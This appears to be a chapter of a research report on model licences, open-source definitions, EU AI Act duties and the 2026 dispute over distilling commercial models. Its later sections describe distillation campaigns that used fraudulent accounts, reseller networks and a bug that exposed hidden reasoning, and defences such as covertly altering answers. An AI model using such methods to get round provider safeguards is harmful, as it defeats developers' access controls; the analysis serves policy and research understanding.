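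Academic groups can now afford to train a small model from random weights. *Alignment Pretraining* puts the cost of each 6.9-billion-parameter model at about $35,000, including post-training, for 20,000 GPU-hours at $1.75 each. That is about a tenth of the estimate for the smallest LLaMA, which is nearly the same size. The newer models were trained on roughly half as much text, using faster GPUs at less than half the hourly price assumed for LLaMA.

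Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a fixed budget is better spent on human or generated data. They tuned three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs of better and worse answers. A generated pair cost one cent for general helpfulness and about two cents for summarising, so $1,000 bought up to 98,000 generated pairs but only 769 human ones. Most of the improvement from generated data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which scores levelled off or fell.

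It took far more spending on human data than on generated data to have an effect. At $13,000, human data beat the best generated data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but did not beat it on summarising for any of them. Another model, used as a judge, chose one Qwen model's summaries over the reference 41% of the time before any tuning and 20% of the time after tuning on $300 of human data. It took about $7,800 of human data to make up the loss. The judge may have rewarded style, as GPT-4 probably did with Vicuna. On a small sample, it agreed with each of two human labellers between 66% and 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

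The one or two cents are also a marginal cost. Banerjee and colleagues generated the answers with an early-stage version of Tülu 3 and had Qwen3-32B choose the better ones. They calculated the cost of running both models at commercial rates, but Ai2, Meta and Alibaba had already paid to develop them.

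## Licences on weights and instruction data

Someone who builds an assistant by training a downloaded base model on a teacher model's answers has to follow the conditions attached to both the model and the answers. Some conditions come from copyright licences, in which an owner permits copying on certain terms, and others come from contracts that the user accepts. One assistant can therefore be subject to rules from several companies.

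### Alpaca's stacked restrictions

Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca for three reasons. Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use only, so Alpaca, which was built on it, had the same limit. The training answers came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using to develop competing models. Alpaca also lacked the safety measures it would need for general use.

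The team also restricted the dataset, placing its 52,000 examples under CC BY-NC 4.0, according to the project's notice as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. This Creative Commons licence lets people copy and adapt a work for non-commercial purposes if they credit its makers. The team also wrote in the notice that people should use models trained on the data only for research.

In March 2023 the software company Databricks trained GPT-J, an older model with a permissive licence, on Alpaca's data. The result, the first version of Dolly, contained nothing from Meta, but the data's terms still ruled out commercial use.

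It is unclear how far courts would enforce each layer. A copyright licence can restrict only what copyright protects, and US courts have held that copyright requires a human author, so the Creative Commons licence may cover little of Alpaca's machine-written text. OpenAI's terms are a contract and don't depend on copyright, but someone who only downloads the dataset may never have agreed to them. It is also unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. Meta's later licences rely partly on contract. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the model agrees to the terms.

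### Releasing a weight difference

When Taori and colleagues announced Alpaca, they released the data and code but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They argued that releasing the weights would add minimal risk because the recipe was so simple. Meta's licence was therefore probably a bigger obstacle than safety concerns.

A month later they published a weight difference instead. The commit history of Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023), the Stanford group's page on Hugging Face, dates the upload to 13 April. The file contains, for every weight in the model,

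Δ = θ(Alpaca) − θ(LLaMA)

Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* provides a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. If a weight is 0.0312 in LLaMA and 0.0315 in Alpaca, the file stores 0.0003. The differences can't be used as a model by themselves, so the release includes instructions for getting LLaMA's weights, converting them to the right format and running a script that adds the differences back.

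In principle, only people with Meta's approval could do this. The method let Stanford publish its work without handing out Meta's weights, but it did little to control who could run Alpaca because LLaMA had already leaked. LMSYS released the first Vicuna the same way.

A weight difference is as large as the model, because ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight. Like a weight difference, a LoRA adapter leaves out the base weights, but the base model's licence still applies to anyone who runs the adapter.

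### Dolly 15k and OpenAssistant

Databricks solved the data problem by asking its staff to write a replacement. In March and April 2023, more than 5,000 employees wrote about 15,000 instructions with answers, covering seven kinds of task such as brainstorming and summarising. The company offered prizes to the most productive contributors and told staff not to use AI tools or copy from the web, except from Wikipedia for certain tasks. It released the dataset, Dolly 15k, under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use if adapted versions keep the same licence. It then trained the permissively licensed Pythia on this data to make Dolly 2.0, which companies could use commercially.

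Banerjee and colleagues estimated that crowd workers would cost $1.30 per example, which comes to about $19,500 for 15,000 examples. Alpaca's generated examples cost less than a cent each, or under $150 for the same number. The Databricks employees' time was probably worth more than crowd work, though the company did not have to pay extra for most of it.

More than 13,500 volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings, nearly three per message. Because people wrote the data, OpenAI's terms did not apply to it, and the organisers released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. However, they based some of their models on LLaMA, which was still subject to Meta's terms, so they had to publish those models in a form that worked only in combination with Meta's weights.

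Few projects have repeated this work at scale, because it is now cheaper to generate the answers with a permissively licensed teacher model. Qwen3, for example, generated answers for Olmo 3's preference data.

### Llama's licence compared with Apache and MIT

Meta dropped the general ban on commercial use with Llama 2 in July 2023, but wrote its own licence instead of adopting a standard one. Apache 2.0 and MIT are short licences that programmers have used for decades. The table compares their main terms:

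| Term | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Yes, below a user threshold | Yes, below a user threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Use policy | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Training other models on the outputs | Prohibited | Allowed, with a naming rule | No restriction | No restriction |
| What a distributor must include | Licence and notice | Licence, notice and "Built with Llama" | Licence, notices and a record of changes | Copyright notice and licence |
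| When rights end | Breach, or certain lawsuits | Breach, or certain lawsuits | Patent rights end after a patent suit over the work | Not stated |

A company whose products together have more than 700 million monthly users needs Meta's permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals. Meta counts users in the month before each version's release, so the clause does not apply to a start-up that passes the threshold later. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the same threshold.

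Meta's Llama 2 licence (2023) prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve other language models. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the ban continued in Llama 3 and ended with Llama 3.1. Since then, anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must start that model's name with "Llama", even if it contains no Llama weights.

Ai2 followed the rule with Tülu 3, whose full name on Hugging Face begins "Llama-3.1-Tulu-3". DeepSeek called one of its distilled models "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B", which breaks the rule because it doesn't begin with "Llama", unless DeepSeek had separate permission.

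The use policy lists prohibited activities, and a user who breaches it also breaches the licence. For example, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans spam, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human. It also withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies based there. All Llama 4 models are multimodal, so a university in the EU has no licence to experiment on them. An EU resident who works for an American company may use them for that job but not for a private project.

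A user also loses the licence by suing Meta over a claim that Llama or its outputs infringe the user's intellectual property. When Meta ends a licence for a breach, the user has to delete the model. Apache's copyright licence is irrevocable, which is safer for a laboratory that wants others to be able to repeat its experiments years later.

### Terms on models released in 2026

Several Chinese developers won users with MIT and Apache licences, and some have now tightened the terms on their largest models. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (August 2026), a Chinese business report, compares the new licences. It attributes the change to developers wanting a share of the income from running open models for paying customers, which has become a large business.

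| Model | Licence | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | Nobody |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Nobody |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | Model-hosting and work-assistant businesses in groups with revenue over $50 million |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba's own | Any model-hosting or work-assistant business |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Model-hosting businesses in groups with revenue over $20 million |
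| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Makers of products with annual revenue over $20 million |

Moonshot AI and MiniMax apply their $20 million thresholds to different revenue. Moonshot AI counts all revenue of the licensee and its affiliates over any 12 months, whether or not it came from Kimi. As Huxiu points out, a start-up that makes $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models would not need an agreement, while a cloud company with revenue of $10 billion would need one before its first Kimi sale. MiniMax counts only revenue from the product concerned.

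Alibaba's "work assistant" category covers programming and office tools, and the licence lists Alibaba's own products as examples. The category does not include translation or shopping tools. The clause mostly protects Alibaba from competitors that use its model.

A developer's licence terms can change quickly from one version to the next. In April 2026, MiniMax banned commercial use of M2.7 without written permission, then relaxed this rule for M3 two months later. Willison (2026) notes that Kimi K2's 2025 licence was the MIT text plus a single requirement that very large products display the model's name. Kimi K3's licence no longer uses the MIT name.

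The thresholds affect few companies so far. Huxiu reports that China's largest independent seller of model access had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below every threshold. DeepSeek instead published V4-Pro's new weights under the MIT licence, which has no such threshold, on the same day that it announced higher prices for its own service.

Meta's licences are now split in a similar way. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. In October it released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters under its own licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes this licence as having "limited commercial terms".

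These changes matter little to most academic safety researchers, who work on small models and do not sell access to them. Older releases also keep their original licences. But licences can differ within a model family. Most Qwen2.5 models use Apache 2.0, for example, while the 3-billion-parameter model has a non-commercial research licence.

### Missing and incorrect dataset licences

Licences on instruction data are harder to check than licences on weights, because people often combine datasets and upload them again. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the origins and licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of the datasets, and at least half of the licences they did list were wrong. The listed licence was often more permissive than the dataset's author had intended.

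The auditors checked the original papers and repositories, which reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30%, or roughly 560. Much of the missing information had therefore been lost when the datasets were copied. Copyright normally reserves the author's rights by default, so a missing licence does not make a dataset free to use.

The audit also found that dataset makers increasingly use software licences, which fit data poorly. The MIT licence, for instance, grants rights to "software" and does not specify whether a model trained on the material must carry the same notice. When a teacher model generated the data, a correct licence from the dataset's author does not show whether the teacher's owner allowed the use.

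### What counts as open source AI

Sources differ on whether a permissive licence on the weights is enough to make a model open source. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls Muse Glimmer open source in its headline. Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, as calling the licence truly open source, but she notes that Meta released only the weights.

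The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a definition for AI in October 2024. Its older definition has ten criteria for software, which Mozilla lists beside its analysis of open releases, and none of them mentions training data. Under the 2024 definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer has to release three things:

- the weights
- the full code for training and running the system
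- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The OSI's definition requires developers to describe all the data they used, including data they can't share, and to explain where to get any that is public or for sale. They do not have to publish the data itself. When the OSI tested the definition, Pythia and Olmo passed, while Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The OSAI Index, a European project that rates models for openness, notes that the OSI does not recognise Llama 4's licence as open.

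Free-software advocates object that nobody can fully study or modify a model without its data. The OSI answers that developers can't lawfully publish some data, such as medical records, and that requiring publication would exclude useful models in those fields. Mozilla describes another case, in which a New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. Meta objected from the opposite direction, saying that there was no single definition of open source AI, and kept using the term for Llama.

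The compromise is reasonable for deciding which projects should get the label, but it is too weak for experiments like Olmo 3 RL-Zero that depend on checking the pretraining text. The "substantially equivalent" test is also hard to apply, because checking it properly would mean paying for pretraining again.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the EU, the definition of an open licence affects developers' legal duties. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and details of its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category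 that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or sets a threshold on the number of users. Llama's licence therefore fails, and those of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max probably fail too because of their revenue clauses. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences qualify.

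Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model usually takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24 GPU-hours, about 0.03% of what Meta used to pretrain the smallest LLaMA. Even turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3. Hardly any fine-tuning study will come close to a third, and researchers who passed that threshold would have to document only their own changes and added data.

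Small models may not count as general-purpose in the first place. The guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough minimum. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the smallest LLaMA, trained on a trillion tokens, used

6 × 6.7 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4 × 10²²

which is below the line. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, used about 7 × 10²³ and is above it.

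The computation used to modify a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much the modification changes the risk. People can remove a model's refusals with very little training, or with none. Someone who publishes such a model will therefore almost never count as its developer under a legal test based on computation, although other laws may still apply to what people do with the model.

The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A model organism that stays inside a laboratory fits that description, but it is less clear whether one still does after its makers put it online for anyone to use.

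### What a safety researcher can train, publish and share

An MIT or Apache licence allows almost everything in this field. Researchers can attack the model, remove its safeguards, train it to misbehave and publish the result, provided they keep the required notices. The remaining limits come from the law and from hosting sites' rules. Developers can't use these licences to stop others from publishing unrestricted versions.

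Llama 3.2's use policy is more awkward for researchers because it prohibits intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures and has no general exception for research. Read literally, the prohibition covers jailbreak experiments and fine-tuning attacks. Researchers have published many of both on Llama models, but a cautious university lawyer could reasonably object. Meta invites researchers to write in if the licence or policy prohibits their work, and it decides case by case. This gives Meta a say over who studies its models' weaknesses, much as the provider of a closed model has.

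Whether the Llama licence allows distillation into other models depends on the version. Angell and colleagues trained a Qwen student on a Llama teacher's answers to study how jailbreaks transfer. The Llama 3 licence would prohibit such an experiment even if the student were never shared outside the laboratory. The Llama 3.1 licence would allow it, and the researchers would have to put "Llama" at the start of the Qwen model's name only if they distributed it.

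Alpaca's data is available for academic studies, including defence experiments like StruQ, but a company that wanted to sell a model defended this way would need to replace the data. Non-commercial Creative Commons licences restrict the purpose of the use, not who the user is. A company's researchers can therefore use such data for a published study with less legal risk than for work that feeds into a product, though the boundary between the two is often unclear.

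For a study that others should be able to extend, the simplest choice is a permissively licensed base model tuned on human-written data or on answers from a permissively licensed teacher model. Answers from a closed commercial model are subject to its owner's terms, which an academic group may find harder to interpret than any licence on weights.

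## The dispute over training on another company's model outputs

In 2023 universities openly trained models on commercial assistants' answers. Taori and colleagues named the OpenAI model whose answers they used to train Alpaca, stated what they had paid for those answers, and published all 52,000 of them. By September 2026 three US security agencies were describing Chinese companies' use of the same basic technique as a threat to American technological leadership.

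How and why companies collect the answers has changed since 2023. The accused companies allegedly sent millions of requests through fake accounts to build products that compete with the teacher model. They also wanted more valuable abilities, such as programming and using software tools, whereas Alpaca mostly learned to answer everyday requests.

### How the complaint developed

OpenAI complained about distillation in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. According to *Distilling the arguments down*, a newsletter post on AI and copyright, the complaint caused a backlash because OpenAI had itself trained on other people's writing without permission, and the companies quickly went quiet. They returned to the subject in February 2026 with more detail. Maldonado reports in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that OpenAI told a congressional committee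 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

American companies distil each other's models too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as an industry standard and distilling closed models as a long-standing grey area. The trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Nvidia used the outputs of Chinese open-weight models to build much of the training data for its latest Nemotron models. Interconnects' author also has an interest in the dispute, having helped build the Olmo models, which are distilled too.

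The large developers object only to distillation without permission. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body, accepts that developers may distil their own models into smaller ones or authorise others to do so. CNAS (2026), a report from an American think tank, notes that OpenAI sells tools for distillation. Alpaca would be hard to classify under this distinction, because Stanford paid for ordinary access and hid nothing, but OpenAI's terms restricted what Stanford could build.

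### Anthropic's allegations

The most detailed public accusation came in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. Anthropic is a party to this dispute. It sells access to Claude, competes with the companies it accuses and supports American limits on chip exports to China. It alleged that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

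| Company accused | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. It says the companies used resellers, who spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. The average in February was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts.

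Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company "with high confidence" using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

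This is fairly specific evidence about who sent the requests, though outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic did not publish the records. It is weaker evidence about what the companies did with the answers. Programmers at an AI company might use Claude to write software without training a model on its replies, and the US agencies later said that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for internal work. The count of 13 million could include some of that use.

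In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts (Stan, *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, 2026). In September the number of accused companies rose to seven. They allegedly used proxy networks, fake accounts and harvested user exchanges (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). LMSYS had also trained Vicuna on other people's conversations, but those users had chosen to post them.

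Anthropic made the September accusations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case of misuse in the report, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), it had found people extracting the reasoning that its models produce before answering, which it hides from users. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 before OpenAI stopped the operation on 28 July and fixed the bug behind it. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but, citing security, gave no technical evidence, which makes its attribution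 much harder to assess than Anthropic's from February.

### The joint advisory

In their September advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

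Their strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests shows how much effort a company put into collecting answers, and is weak evidence of how its model would have performed without them.

The advisory also lists which American models each company allegedly copied. For DeepSeek, the agencies name twelve models that it distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the twelve came out later:

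| Alleged source for V3 and R1 | Released |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

OpenAI did not use the remaining two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". The first could mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, in which case three of the twelve models existed before R1. But DeepSeek kept updating both R1 and V3. It could have used a few more of the twelve for its May 2025 update to R1, and it released versions of V3 until December 2025, late enough to have used all twelve. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls outside the period the agencies give.

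The dates also conflict for MiniMax. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, among the sources for MiniMax's M2, which came out in October, though they may again mean a later version of M2. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under the Apache licence, so Moonshot did not need permission to train on its outputs.

The companies may still have distilled American models. The agencies may have listed every model that a company queried and then attached the names of its best-known products. But the advisory doesn't reliably establish which teacher model contributed to which student model, and readers would need to know that to judge how much the copying helped.

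The agencies recommend that American AI companies watch for suspicious accounts and usage, share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, and "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

### How much distillation explains

DeepSeek has partly answered the charge by saying that the OpenAI answers in V3's training data were incidental. That would not explain the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic later traced to DeepSeek. Anthropic's February post includes no response from the companies it accuses. CyberScoop had asked Moonshot for comment by the time it published its article.

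Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges isn't enough to show whether this is true. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under 1% of the February total, and they are little data for a company that trains on trillions of tokens. But Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a Qwen model's mathematics scores with only 1,000 reasoning traces, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could noticeably improve a model.

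R1-Zero is some evidence that the companies' own work contributed to their models' abilities. DeepSeek trained it without worked examples from a teacher model, so its improvement over the base model came from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning, even if the base model's training data included some answers from OpenAI's models.

In 2023, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Stan reports that several smaller companies that Anthropic has accused have since overtaken ByteDance. This is what one would expect if distillation helped a great deal, but the comparison is imperfect because the companies differ in many other ways. A proper test would train two copies of the same base model, one with the American models' answers and one without, and only the accused companies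 have the material to run it.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation adds to the threat before they adopt new restrictions. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank paper, argues that governments should act now because companies' defences are not enough and some of the copied abilities could have military uses. It cites more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the Chinese military. The requests date from 2023 and 2024, before most of the alleged campaigns, so they can show demand for AI but not that distilled models met it.

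Anthropic also raises the security concern that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on a broad set of ChatGPT's answers picked up some of its refusals. But a company that collects only answers about programming would have few refusals to copy, so Anthropic is probably right about the narrow campaigns it describes, although a developer can add its own safety tuning afterwards.

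The other argument is that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so it strengthens the case for export controls. How well this argument holds depends on the method. The teacher model runs on its owner's computers, and fine-tuning on finished answers can take little computing. Alpaca's took 24 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning on tasks the teacher generated takes far more computing, so the argument is stronger there.

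### Copyright, contracts and trade secrets

Copyright gives the American companies little protection, because it requires a human author. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where a federal appeals court applied this rule to a machine-made picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. If nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers, training on them is not infringement. Karim adds that copyright does not cover ideas or methods of operation, and a student model mostly learns a way of behaving.

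Under *Thaler*, a person who substantially edits or arranges a model's output may still own a copyright in the result, but that person would usually be the customer. OpenAI's terms also give users any rights the company has in the answers they receive.

Critics often compare these complaints with those of authors whose books AI companies used for training. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's February accusations beside the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay authors in a settlement over pirated copies of their books. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the legal positions differ. The authors had copyright in their books and no contract with Anthropic, whereas the AI companies have contracts with their users and probably no copyright in their models' answers.

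Breach of contract is therefore the American companies' most direct claim. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the campaigns as violations of their terms of service. But if a laboratory bought access from a reseller, only the reseller may have accepted the terms. The American company would then have to prove that the reseller acted on the laboratory's behalf. It would also have to win damages and collect them from a company in China. Closing accounts is quicker, but the resellers replace them.

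Trade-secret law could reach further in some cases. In the US, the owner of a secret must take reasonable steps to protect it, and someone who obtains it by deception can be liable even without a contract. Studying a lawfully obtained product is allowed. Answers that a company sells to millions of customers are hard to call secret, but the company has a stronger claim over reasoning that it encrypts and withholds, particularly when someone has used fake accounts and a software bug to get it. A court would still have to decide whether the reasoning behind a single answer has value as a secret.

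The US government can also act without a court case. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April 2026, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or be added to the Entity List, which restricts a foreign organisation's access to American technology. These measures could hurt even companies that aren't bound by a contract. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the US can stop distillation.

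### The new defences

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced new measures that, in general terms, restrict access to Claude's reasoning. The company says early evidence shows that distillers are harvesting around 90% to 99% less data. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens harvested is now "10 to 100 times lower".

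That is a large reduction by Anthropic's own count, but the count can include only activity the company detects. It also doesn't measure how good a student model someone could still train. If MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges had fallen by 99%, 130,000 would have remained, which is two and a half times the number of examples used to train Alpaca.

OpenAI described its defences in November. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Classifiers now check for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools. If someone edits an earlier message, the system drops the reasoning that followed it.

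OpenAI justifies hiding its models' reasoning with an experiment on coding and defensive security, in which student models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after light reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that some defences that look effective straight after distillation fail once the student has further reinforcement learning. The two results may differ because of how much reinforcement learning the students received. If so, hiding the reasoning would slow down a company with little computing power more than one with enough for long reinforcement learning runs.

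### What researchers lose

Hiding a model's reasoning prevents some experiments. Muennighoff and colleagues built s1 using Gemini's reasoning traces, and *The Distillation Game* compared traces from three commercial models. A group that wanted to repeat such work with a new closed model as the teacher might have only summaries to train on. O'Shei objects that ordinary users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. Safety researchers who study whether a model's reasoning reveals its intentions also need to see it.

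Altered answers could do more damage to research, because the researcher might not know about them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) demonstrates one method, which changes the teacher model's sampling to favour words that would make a student model learn badly, while keeping the teacher's accuracy about the same. In a talk at FAR.AI, the speaker described a setting where the teacher still got 80% of problems right, but students trained on its traces scored about 45% instead of 62%. Most of the traces looked reasonable. A few contained oddities, such as fragments of code in a school problem about money, and the speaker expected that someone could write a filter to remove them.

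A filter that checks only final answers, like the one in DS2-Instruct, would miss this because the final answers are as accurate as before. A group that unknowingly trained on such traces might conclude that distillation works poorly or that its student model was too small to learn.

Academic projects can also resemble the behaviour that companies monitor for. Anthropic lists the signs of an attack as large volume in a few areas, repetitive structure and content suited to training. Self-Instruct, which sent GPT-3 the same prompt format thousands of times, would show all of them. So would a safety study that uses a commercial model to score its results, since Anthropic includes repeated grading against a set of criteria among DeepSeek's suspicious tasks. If a provider altered those scores, it would introduce errors into the study even though no model was trained on the outputs. Anthropic has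 also tightened checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, which it says people had exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

Refusing a suspicious request would be much better for research than quietly changing the answer, because a refused researcher can appeal or choose another model. But a refused distiller would also learn that the provider had detected them, which is presumably why the agencies prefer subtle changes. A provider could reduce the conflict by registering research projects and promising them unaltered answers, though it would then decide who counts as a researcher.

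Open-weight teachers avoid most of these problems. A researcher who runs Qwen or DeepSeek locally sees all of the model's reasoning, and nobody can change its answers partway through a study. But the agencies allege that Alibaba and DeepSeek distilled American models to improve these models. If they are right, many academic datasets, including the Qwen3 answers that Ai2 used for Olmo 3, already contain second-hand material from Claude and GPT.
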